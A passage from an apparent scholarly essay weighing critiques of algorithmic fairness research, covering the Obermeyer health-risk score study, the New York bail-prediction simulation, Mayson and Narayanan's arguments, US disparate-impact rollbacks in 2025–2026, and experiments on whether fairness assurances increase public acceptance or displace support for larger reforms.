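Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes three automated systems. Indiana tried to automate decisions about welfare eligibility, which badly harmed some of the state's poorest people. Los Angeles County ranks homeless people to decide who gets scarce housing. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk model for child abuse and neglect that brings poor families far more scrutiny. Eubanks says that the book's real subject is poverty and that these systems continue old ways of treating the poor. Abebe and colleagues think the book reached people who would never have read one on poverty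 policy. This is plausible, but they offer no figures.

The Los Angeles case is some of the most direct evidence they have against the displacement claim. They cite Eubanks's account that a city strategy on homelessness in January 2016 drew on the ranking system, and that more money for low-income housing and homelessness services followed. Perhaps a list of people waiting for beds made the shortage harder to deny. It is a single case, and the money might have come anyway. Eubanks also dislikes the system because it treats housing as something to ration, when she thinks it ought to be a right. Still, a technical system that improved the allocation of a scarce good came before an increase in its supply, and if the displacement claim were right, we would expect the reverse.

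The danger is that people's attention stays on the machine. In 2019 technology reporters covered a Finnish start-up that was paying a prison for inmates to label articles for an AI system. Some critics replied that this was an old form of labour exploitation and that the AI was nothing special. A country could ban prisoners from labelling data and leave all other prison work unchanged. Sebastian Benthall makes the same complaint about the whole debate, arguing that "AI ethics" has become an awkward name for worries about a few very large companies. Blaming a machine can also be comfortable. The philosopher Edward Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that criticism of AI can obscure people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

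### The health score that predicted cost

A study of American hospitals shows what can happen after researchers find bias in an algorithm. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science* in October 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Researchers can rarely inspect such products, but this team had the score's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later medical records. They studied 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

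Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The developers wanted to find people with complex health needs, but they trained the score to predict the cost of a patient's care. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because they got less care. Across the whole sample, black patients averaged 1.9 active illnesses and $8,442 a year in costs, while white patients averaged 1.2 illnesses and $7,540. Dividing average cost by average number of illnesses gives a rough figure of $4,400 per illness for black patients and $6,300 for white patients.

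The score was well calibrated for cost, meaning that black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. The product would therefore have passed a calibration test against the manufacturer's own target. The fault was the choice of cost as the target, and Abebe and colleagues want people to argue about this kind of decision.

The researchers calculated that removing the bias would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Only the top 3% qualify automatically, so the number of places would stay the same, but 288 in every thousand would go to different people.

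According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients and then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with illness. The new target cut the bias by 86% on one measure. But the study had not named the product, and eight of the largest health insurers declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

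State officials in New York named the product in a letter to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the score as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product wasn't discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, also used the study to argue against biased algorithms. New York has since told insurers to test outside data and AI for unfair discrimination before using them, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. But that instruction covers underwriting and pricing, and it may not have been a response to the study.

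So the result was a better score rather than structural reform. Nobody enlarged the programme, and the new target did not address why black patients get less care. In their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the officials explained that past spending favours white patients "who have had greater access to healthcare". They had seen the larger problem, but they demanded a change to the software. This fits the narrowing claim rather well. It gives less support to the displacement claim, because it's hard to say what larger reform New York would have attempted without the study, and the study gave people who want equal access to care a number to quote.

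The correction was also worthwhile because a high score here leads to help rather than jail, and Green favours this kind of use in his later work.

Most of the relevant research on health care algorithms seems to be about how to fix them. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* reviewed 58 studies, and 41 dealt only with ways to reduce bias or known disparities. But the reviewers searched only for studies of how algorithms affect disparities and how to reduce them, so their count can't show how many researchers were asking whether hospitals should use these algorithms at all.

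### Studying the people in charge

Obermeyer and colleagues measured patients to judge a product. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues want researchers to go further and study the powerful. In a 2018 paper co-written with Joi Ito, Barabas had argued that courts should look for interventions that lower risk instead of better ways to predict it. *Studying Up* (2020) takes its title from a term used by the anthropologist Laura Nader, who in 1972 urged her colleagues to study the top of society as well as the bottom. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) describes the proposal as examining the companies, regulators and others who gain most from an algorithm.

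In a bail court, a researcher who studied up might calculate how often each judge sets bail that defendants can't pay, instead of predicting which defendants will miss their hearings. The statistical methods would be much the same, but the researcher would be scrutinizing officials. Green's "epistemic reform" has a similar aim, since he wants the public to use risk scores as evidence about courts. But courts and companies control the records, and they have less reason to release them when they are the ones under study.

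Some technical researchers already work with the people these systems affect. The statistician Kristian Lum invited people who had been through the bail system to speak at academic conferences, which led to a joint tutorial on pretrial detention at the 2018 fairness conference. Activists in Silicon Valley have tried to create new data for bail hearings, such as evidence of a defendant's support in the community. Such data could win some people their release, but using it accepts that release should depend on evidence about the defendant.

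Fairness researchers have also said that some systems are beyond repair. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus wrote in *Nature* in February 2020 that an algorithmic solution can "paper over a system that needs fundamental change", and cited predictive policing as a problem that accuracy won't solve. Stoyanovich and Wood assign the article to data science students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. These examples count against a strong form of the narrowing claim, at least regarding what fairness researchers tell others in their field.

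### Bietti on "ethics bashing"

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti defends a related subject, moral philosophy, from a similar attack. Bietti uses "ethics bashing" for the habit of treating ethics as nothing more than what companies do in its name. The human rights expert Philip Alston, for instance, joked at an event in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Others tell people to choose law or justice instead. Bietti replies that law and justice aren't alternatives to ethics. Calling a company's ethics board a sham is a moral judgement, and people need moral reasons to say which laws would be better.

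In the version of the paper in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti also makes the acceptance claim, arguing that the boards can mislead the public into thinking that a contested policy has become acceptable, and so create "a legitimacy buffer" for the company. The example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts may stay up while the company goes on designing its news feed as it pleases. Bietti concludes that serious ethical work has to happen mainly outside companies and without depending on their money.

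Applied to fairness metrics, the argument would be that a company's misuse of error rates is no reason to stop measuring them. That seems right, but the parallel is limited because moral philosophers can ask whether a jail or a surveillance programme should exist, a question that error rates can't settle. Bietti also makes the defence a little too easy by suggesting that what companies call ethics may have "nothing 'ethical' in it". If every bad example is dismissed as not real ethics, ethics can never be at fault. Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) instead examines what people who use the label do in practice. That is the better test for fairness work too, since a metric that could help reformers may still be used mostly in vendors' marketing.

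### What the two sides disagree about

The critics already accept much of what Abebe and colleagues propose. Green praises statistical studies that helped campaigners against stop-and-frisk policing, which is diagnostic work, and he uses the theorem about risk scores as a rebuttal. Powles and Nissenbaum want citizens to be able to contest any system that affects them, which would require someone to examine the system first. Using an algorithm to draw attention to a larger problem is more divisive, because Benthall thinks people never look past the algorithm. But Powles, Green and Ochigame all write about algorithms in order to discuss power, so they can hardly object to the method.

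Abebe and colleagues disagree with Ochigame most about computing's role as a formalizer. Ochigame's history suggests that when people agree to argue about a formula, the company that owns it tends to win. Abebe and colleagues hope the argument will spread from the formula to the institution. In their one example of this, the difficulty of defining pretrial risk led some people to change the scores and others to ask whether courts should use scores at all. The argument didn't spread in the hospital case, perhaps because hardly anyone wanted to end a programme that gives sick people more nurses, whereas courts faced an organised movement that wanted to end the practice.

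The two sides also disagree about what an institution will do with a diagnosis. The critics expect it to pay for a repair and carry on with a better reputation. Abebe and colleagues expect that to happen sometimes, but think campaigners can use the same findings to demand more. Both predictions are about particular places, and Abebe and colleagues' examples are too few, and too obviously chosen to illustrate a point, to show which outcome is more common.

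## The views that fairer scores help now and that fairness work changes little

Green, Ochigame, and Abebe and colleagues judge fairness work largely by whether it helps or hinders larger reform. Some researchers think its effect on people in court this week is a more urgent test. If a better score would stop a judge from jailing a defendant by mistake, that is a strong reason to use it, because the defendant can't wait for the country to decide the future of prisons. Arvind Narayanan complains instead that fairness work has made little difference to anyone.

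### A simulation of bail decisions in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), provides the best-known evidence for using scores now. The researchers used the records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, about 74% of whom judges had released. They trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court, the only risk New York law required judges to consider. The algorithm used the charge, criminal history and age, but not race. They then estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had decided whom to jail.

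Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Judges may have jailed some of them because of signs of risk that were visible in the courtroom but aren't in the file. In that case, the jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with the same records, and an algorithm trained on the released defendants would underestimate the risk of the jailed ones.

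The researchers got around this by using two facts: courts assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 do. The algorithm then chooses the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. Because all 900 were actually released, the researchers don't have to guess how those 100 would have behaved. If 60 of them had missed court, the algorithm would have jailed as many people as the strict judge, but with 75 missed appearances instead of 112.

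This method can test only what happens when the algorithm jails more people than a lenient judge did. To let it release people whom judges had jailed, the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. In that larger simulation, the algorithm cut missed court appearances, which the researchers label "crime" in these figures, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. Alternatively, it cut jailing by up to 41.9%, from about 26 of every 100 defendants to 15, with no increase in missed appearances. The researchers also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They calculated that the algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

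Both figures assume that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations, but judges given real scores have often overruled them. This assumption matters a great deal to the dispute over displacement. Suppose a county jails 1,000 people a year before trial. A larger reform might pass in five years and would then spare 800 of them a year, or 4,000 people over the next ten years. A score that spares 200 people a year could start at once, but adopting it would leave the larger reform with only a 20% chance of passing. Adopting the score would still spare more people on average over the ten years, unless the reform would otherwise have had a better than 65% chance.

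If judges mostly ignore the score, so that it spares only 50 people a year, the threshold falls to about 31%, and a fairly small loss of support for the larger reform would outweigh the benefit. The case for helping people now is therefore strong only if scores work roughly as they do in the simulation.

### Mayson on what replaces a rejected score

Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that rejecting algorithms is at best a superficial remedy, because a judge without a score still has to guess. She compares all prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If police have arrested black people more often than white people, anyone who uses past arrests to predict future ones will expect more among black people, whether they use a formula or instinct. Judges tend to rely on the same facts as algorithms, such as criminal history, and add errors of their own, such as giving too much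 weight to the current charge. A researcher can also measure a formula's effect on each race, whereas a judge may not know why a particular defendant looked like a bad risk.

In Pennsylvania, grassroots groups had effectively halted a sentencing tool that state law required, partly because it was "rooted in the racial disparities" of the courts. Mayson thinks that without the tool the disparities would remain in judges' predictions, where they are harder to see. Mayson accuses the critics of diversion too, warning that a campaign against algorithms "might distract from the real problem", which is prediction itself.

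Mayson admits that the evidence that algorithms are more accurate "is not watertight". A score can also seem more scientific than it is, do more widespread damage than one bad judge, and compound disparities if a court adds it to a judge's own guess. This last caveat is more serious than it looks, because American courts usually do add the score to the judge's guess. Comparing algorithms with judges therefore means comparing two things that courts rarely have to choose between. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are also sceptical of the claim that machines should decide because people decide badly, which they call the "Awful Human Argument". They reply that algorithms change the nature of a decision as well as who makes it.

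Courts could also use less prediction of either kind. The advocacy groups that opposed pretrial scores in 2018 wanted courts to release most accused people without assessing their risk. Mayson doubts that the justice system will stop managing people by risk, so much of the disagreement with Green is about what is politically likely.

Mayson also criticizes fairness metrics, saying that an algorithm required to have equal error rates does "race-specific risk sorting" and that people who think courts shouldn't predict crime should say so openly instead of hampering the predictions. Mayson would also forbid coercion based on risks that courts can't measure without racial distortion, and would usually have courts respond to high risk with support. Green made similar proposals two years later, so someone can defend the use of scores over judges' own assessments and still want structural reform.

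### Why Narayanan thinks fairness work has changed little

In an essay written in 2025 and published in 2026, Narayanan starts by judging the movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He lists only a few partial successes: Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, Amazon scrapped a gender-biased CV-screening program, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for these changes, and counts that pressure as a notable achievement.

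Narayanan thinks harms persist elsewhere partly because a statistical disparity may be a symptom of a broken institution, which needs its own reform movement. Another reason is that people often can't get an explanation or appeal a decision. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, and one such scandal led the Dutch cabinet to resign in 2021. He thinks institutions resist appeals more than they resist correcting a disparity, because appeals need staff, and saving on staff was a major reason to automate.

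His remaining reason is that some disputes are about what a society owes to people it has treated unjustly. In 2016 Amazon said it chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery by cost and efficiency. Reporters found that a black resident's chance of living in one of those neighbourhoods was less than half a white resident's. One could find a fairness metric to justify almost any response, from doing nothing to equalising delivery completely. Narayanan thinks that the public should decide how much of the country's past injustice a delivery company has to make up for, and that scholars can't settle the question by proposing better definitions of fairness.

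All three reasons are plausible, but the judgment of the movement's record relies on well-known cases, which probably understate what it has done. When a bank drops a biased model before using it, the news doesn't cover it. The repair of the hospital score that predicted costs also shows that a fix can be worthwhile even when it doesn't address the larger problem.

Narayanan agrees with much of the critique. He accepts the narrowing claim because he thinks racial disparity came to dominate the debate at the expense of other objections. He also thinks companies co-opted the movement, and that sellers of hiring software got good publicity from bias audits while avoiding tests of whether their products worked. He calls making an algorithm fair "a bandage for a bandage" when the algorithm itself distracts from a failing institution. But he doesn't accept the displacement claim, because he finds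 it unclear whether fairness work makes things worse or merely fails to help. He considers the question of which systems should exist vitally important but "somewhat blunt".

### Studying the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning whole organisations, including the officials who set the goals, the software that applies them and the staff who deal with the public. He thinks calling an algorithm fair in isolation is a category error, because what happens to people depends on the whole organisation.

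The officials' part is harder than programmers tend to assume. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators find out what they value by choosing between actual policies, rather than by ranking their values first and then looking for a policy to match. An algorithm's goal has to be set in advance, and the person who sets it may be a programmer with no authority to do so. Narayanan reports that when hospitals began using algorithms to allocate organs for transplant, the change favoured utilitarian aims, such as saving the most years of life, over other ideas of who deserves an organ. This seems to have happened without much public debate. It is a clear case of depoliticisation, and a test for racial disparities would not have revealed it.

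He also wants researchers to compare costs they usually leave out. Suppose an agency has $1 million for grants of $1,000, and 60% of applicants are in serious need. If it picks applicants at random, it makes 1,000 grants and reaches 600 people in serious need. If it spends $200,000 on a model that raises the share to 70%, it can afford only 800 grants and reaches 560, so it would do better without the model. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that this can happen under certain conditions.

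Another of his examples addresses how risky a person must be before jail is justified, a question the New York bail study leaves open. Megan Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays a grave harm. The researchers concluded that a person must pose an extremely high risk of serious crime to justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify such people. This quantitative research challenges pretrial detention itself, which supports Abebe and colleagues' hopes for what technical work could do.

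Narayanan calls for a "third wave" of research that falls between work on adjusting models and work on whether to build them. Most of this research has yet to be done. One obstacle is that an organisation that refuses to pay for appeals may not welcome researchers who want to measure the harm its refusal does.

### American politics since 2025

Narayanan disagrees with the critics most about depoliticisation. They think fairness work succeeds in making political questions look technical, while he calls this a "mirage". Supporters could present a fairness test as mere enforcement of existing discrimination law, which seemed to avoid a public argument about redistribution. But someone still had to decide how far to correct a disparity, and that is a question of values. He recalls Solon Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet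 resistance once people saw them that way.

The resistance has since come, though mainly against an older idea, disparate-impact liability. Under this standard, a practice that hurts one group much more than another can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm, unless there is a good enough reason for the practice. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the standard as far as possible, because it "undermines our national values", according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?*. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its investigators to close all pending charges based on it, as Dorsey & Whitney (2025) report. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed the standard from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

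Other agencies followed in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned the standard for lending, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), and the Education Department dropped it for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In June the Justice Department issued an opinion that liability for disparate impact alone is unconstitutional, according to HR Law Watch's *Disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026). Prosecutors and regulators may still cite unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination. These changes return federal enforcement to what Alan Freeman called the perpetrator's perspective.

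The law is still unsettled. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue even if the EEOC won't act for them. The lending rule faces two lawsuits (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). The Supreme Court is due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case (Law360, *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*). Fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, which the fair housing group NFHA (2026) welcomed.

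LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its law against "algorithmic discrimination" in May 2026, before it took effect, with a new law due to start in January 2027. A federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

The other is Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gives instructions for carrying it out. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says these instructions read more like rules for high-risk contracts than a political attack. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing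 public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* says agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and that the instructions lapse in December 2027 unless the office extends them. Opponents of fairness work can therefore depoliticise too, since an openly political order became a procurement check for "unbiased" AI.

These events are only a rough test of Narayanan's claim. Conservatives opposed disparate-impact liability long before anyone worried about algorithms, and the Justice Department had tried a similar rollback in January 2021, as Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program notes. Trump would probably have signed the 2025 order even if nobody had studied COMPAS. Colorado's law is a better test because it was about algorithms.

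Still, the opponents' reasons suggest that fairness work never made the issue apolitical. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026 partly because, it argued, they effectively make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The same objection applies to some fairness metrics. In the earlier example of a score with equal error rates, a "high" rating meant a 78% chance of reoffending in one group and 47% in the other. People who think the state should ignore race would object to that once they understood it, however technical the calculation. Supporters of the rollback don't treat the matter as technical. *Trump Admin Strikes Against DEI on 'Disparate Impact'* (O'Neil, 2026) presents it as a blow against diversity programmes and critical race theory.

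The claim that fairness researchers left their values undefended is harder to support. Narayanan says they generally avoided trying to change public opinion, and that one reason he heard was that persuasion takes too long. The speed of the rollback gives the claim some support, since agencies could drop their own rules without a vote in Congress. But Colorado's legislators had voted for their law, and it still didn't last. And no one knows whether a more open defence would have won people over or provoked the backlash sooner.

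Both explanations may be true. If so, the critics' claim about depoliticisation needs a limit, because a metric may discourage debate about a question within a court or a company but can't stop a government from reopening it. The rollback may eventually provide evidence about displacement too. If fairness rules had been reducing the demand for larger reforms, weakening the rules should revive some of that demand, but the rollback began less than two years ago, which is too recent to tell.

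## Whether assurances of fairness make people accept a system

The rollback of American discrimination rules may not show how assurances of fairness affect public opinion, even years from now, because it has no control group. Several researchers have run randomised experiments on such assurances, mostly for hiring software, and the results bear directly on the acceptance claim. None of these experiments seems to have measured whether an assurance also makes people less willing to ban or restrict the algorithm, so the nearest evidence on the displacement claim comes from experiments on environmental policy.

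### Telling people that an algorithm is fair

The most useful test covers bail as well as hiring. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 1,193 Americans. In the bail experiment, everyone read about an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and recommends whom to release. The control group read nothing more, while a second group also read that the algorithm was equally likely to recommend release for defendants of any demographic group. Others read either that it favoured groups courts had historically mistreated or that it favoured groups courts had historically preferred.

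Compared with the control group, people who read about equal treatment rated the algorithm 1.14 points higher for fairness and 0.88 points higher for trust, on scales from 0 to 6, and were more supportive of its use. In the hiring experiment, equal treatment again raised perceived fairness and support. Liberals and conservatives gave the equal-treatment algorithm similar ratings in both experiments. So the assurance of fairness did increase acceptance here, at least of the algorithm itself. But it described formal equality in plain words. Assurances about calibration or error-rate balance take longer to explain and might increase acceptance less.

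Some participants first read two paragraphs about how courts or employers had discriminated against certain groups and still did. This made no detectable difference to the ratings. A critic of fairness work might hope that people who know an institution is unjust would be less impressed by a fair algorithm inside it. Two paragraphs aren't much, but the result suggests that publicising an institution's injustice won't by itself stop an assurance of fairness from making people more willing to accept its algorithm.

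Lima and colleagues also asked people to imagine that the algorithm was in use and rate the fairness of bail or hiring decisions as a whole. Testing Green's argument about legitimation requires this measurement, because it concerns the institution. The researchers left these ratings out of their main analysis for lack of space, but they put the data online, so someone could analyze them.

Other experiments on hiring mostly agree that fairness claims raise approval. Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters*, ran three experiments with 1,382 people. Participants who learned that an algorithm led to more women or racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did found it more trustworthy and were more willing to adopt it. Those who learned that it led to fewer such hires found it less trustworthy and were less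 willing to adopt it, as one would expect if assurances and exposés both affect opinion. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that a certification label made people trust an AI system more and more willing to use it. The label eased worries about privacy more than those about how well the system worked.

Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler found the opposite, according to the University of Kansas's *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*. They put nearly 250 people through a mock job application, then accepted or rejected them. Some were told that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased. The claim helped when the decision-maker was a human manager, with or without an algorithm. When an algorithm decided alone, applicants who heard the claim thought the process less fair than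 applicants who heard nothing. But the experiment was small. It had three kinds of decision-maker, two outcomes and at least two descriptions, so each combination had about 20 people.

For *Communicating with job candidates about the ethical use of AI*, Xiong and Kim wrote job advertisements for an invented company, based on New York City's rules on bias audits in hiring. People trusted the company more when its advertisement mentioned an outside audit, or offered candidates information about the AI, than when it only mentioned the AI. But most remained sceptical that AI could reduce bias, even with an audit.

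People may believe a fairness claim that a researcher presents as fact but discount one that sounds like a sales pitch, which would reconcile these results. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in whether participants were onlookers or applicants. If it is right, vendors' marketing does little to legitimise their systems, and a favourable academic paper, such as the one Pymetrics used to call itself "independently audited", does more.

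The results also depend on whom researchers ask. Most participants in these experiments will never face a bail hearing, so they are a reasonable stand-in for voters but not for defendants. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that welfare recipients reject AI-supported benefit decisions significantly more often than other people do, even when they are promised faster answers.

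### Deserved and undeserved acceptance

Greater trust in a system is a problem only when it isn't a response to a real improvement in the system. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, equal treatment was part of the scenario, so participants who trusted the algorithm more were drawing a sensible conclusion. The critics need evidence that people also trust algorithms that haven't improved, or that their trust in a fair score extends to the jailing it supports.

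There is some evidence that people can trust a system more without the system having improved. Northeastern University reports that Yakov Bart and colleagues found people consider hiring algorithms fairest when the algorithms are "blind" to race, gender and age. But blindness is a poor guide to how an algorithm treats groups. COMPAS does not use race as an input, and its error rates still differed by race. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that its algorithm is blind without having fixed anything.

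People may also fail to notice when a system is unfair. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), researchers assigned 713 people to a "red" or a "blue" group and had an AI model make decisions about them. Whether the model treated the groups equally had no reliable effect on people's willingness to keep dealing with it or to improve their qualifications. It affected how fair they thought the model was in only one of the experiment's two versions. In that version, perceived fairness averaged 19.4 under the fair model, and 18.8 and 17.3 for the two groups under the unfair one. The standard deviations were around 5, so even the larger gap was modest.

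Green worries that trust in an algorithm will spread to the institution using it, but the best evidence concerns the opposite direction. For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues asked 4,200 American adults about police use of AI. People were much more supportive when the local sheriff would use a tool than when the FBI would, but they didn't respond to whether the agency had the resources and expertise to use it well. They judged the tool by the agency behind it. Both effects could occur, but an agency that people already trust would have less need of a fairness certificate, because that trust would extend to its tools.

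In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans about election audits. They found that who conducted an audit, and how, affected confidence much more than its findings did, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. By analogy, an algorithm with moderate faults might gain public confidence from a careful audit that reports them. But this research concerned legitimate election results, where the facts support more confidence.

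### Diversity programmes and discrimination claims

Psychologists have studied undeserved acceptance more directly in the workplace. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reported six experiments on whether a company's diversity policy, training or award changes how people judge its treatment of women and minorities. White people and men thought companies with such programmes were fairer, even when it was clear that the company had disadvantaged women or minorities, for example through biased promotions or unequal pay. Participants also became less sensitive to discrimination and harsher towards employees who complained of it.

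This is close to what critics of algorithmic fairness fear, and later experiments extended the finding. In *It's fair for us* (2015), Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found that even women, who had something to lose, thought a company was fairer to women when it offered diversity training. They were also less supportive of suing it for sexism, although its hiring had disadvantaged women. A Harvard summary of the study notes that future research could test whether women of colour react in the same way. In *Insidious procedures* (2015), Kirby, Kaiser and Major concluded that a diversity award can make a company's biased personnel procedures look legitimate. Kaiser and Major worked on all of these experiments, so they are more one group's extensions of its own work than independent replications.

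Still, these findings are only an analogy for fairness metrics. Unlike a diversity award, a bias audit measures whom a company promotes, so a competent audit would have found the unequal promotions that Kaiser's participants overlooked. The analogy is therefore closest for assurances that involve no measurement, such as a statement of fairness principles. Dover, Kaiser and Major (2019) review this research in *Mixed signals* and advise organisations to build accountability into their diversity programmes, not to drop them.

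Judges may be open to the same mistake. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for cases in which judges took the existence of measures such as an anti-discrimination policy or a grievance procedure as a sign that the employer had obeyed the law, without asking whether the measures worked. Judges did this more often over time, and most often when the plaintiff had little clout or when the legal theory required a ruling on aspects of the organisation that a court can't observe. The inner workings of a hiring algorithm seem to fit the last description well.

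Using the same data, Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred uncritically to such structures. Unlike the psychology experiments, this research concerns real judges and real consequences, but nobody assigned policies to employers at random. Companies with good procedures may discriminate less and deserve to win more often. Judges may also have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards. A sample of written opinions also misses disputes that the parties settled. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) points out that Edelman's 2016 book, *Working Law*, left open when a symbolic structure might be effective. For algorithms, the answer probably depends on whether a court can see the test results and whether a bad result has consequences.

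### Fair procedures and bad outcomes

In research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, people accept an unfavorable decision, such as a lost case or a ticket, more readily if they think the procedure was fair, meaning that they could tell their side and that the official seemed neutral and treated them with respect. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of people who have dealt with the police or courts. Such surveys make it hard to separate cause from effect, since someone who already trusts the courts will probably also judge their procedures favorably.

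Tyler's theory supports the critics in one respect. It holds that acceptance depends on whether a procedure seems fair, so a court could gain acceptance by looking neutral while its results stay as harsh as before. But an assurance about error rates addresses only neutrality, and doesn't give defendants a chance to speak or more respectful treatment. If Tyler is right, a real opportunity to challenge a score would increase acceptance more than a fairness metric would, and that acceptance would be better deserved.

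Self-interest limits the effect of such assurances. In the online experiment in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), getting a favourable decision raised people's ratings of an algorithm's fairness by more than a description of strong bias against particular groups lowered them. A person whom a judge has jailed on the basis of a score is unlikely to be much reassured by its calibration. If fairness assurances legitimise a system, they probably do so mainly among people whom its decisions don't affect, who are most of the electorate.

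### Small reforms and support for larger ones

People's approval of a fair algorithm doesn't show that the algorithm displaces their support for larger reforms. Someone can like a fairer risk score and still want to end pretrial detention. To test for displacement, researchers have to measure support for the larger reform with and without the smaller one, as they have done with environmental policies.

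Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, environmental activists and government officials about strict regulations, then described a voluntary effort by companies and asked again. In one example (Malhotra 2019), the regulation was a ban on plastic food and drink packaging. The companies' alternative was packaging with either 70% or 30% recycled content, adopted by either half the industry or all of it.

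All three groups became less supportive of regulation. In the researchers' simulations, supporters of regulation prevailed 68% of the time when companies did nothing. That share fell to 4% if the whole industry made the stronger commitment, and to 16% if it made the weaker one. Commitments by half the industry had little effect. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

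By analogy, one vendor's claim to have a fair product should do little to forestall a ban, but a weak standard that every vendor adopts could do a lot. A softer version of the Partnership on AI's ten requirements for risk scores could have had this effect if all the vendors had signed up to it. The experiments also show why an industry might want to pay for such a standard. This makes the interest claim more plausible, but it doesn't show that technology companies acted on that motive. One weakness of the experiments is that participants answered the same question twice within minutes, and some may have changed their answer because they guessed the researchers expected it.

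Six experiments on carbon taxes, published in 2019, bear even more directly on the displacement claim. The larger reform was a tax of $40 a ton, and the smaller was a "nudge" that enrols households in a renewable energy plan unless they opt out. Participants could approve both, so supporting the nudge didn't require giving up the tax. The table shows the share who supported the tax when they considered it first or alone, and the share when the nudge was also available or came first.

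| Participants | Tax first or alone | With the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| 201 adults | 70% | 55% |
| Adults who read that the tax would raise the cost of necessities | 45% | 26% |
| Alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Adults in the last experiment | 70% | 60% |
| The same experiment, with a note that the nudge would achieve little | 70% | 72% |

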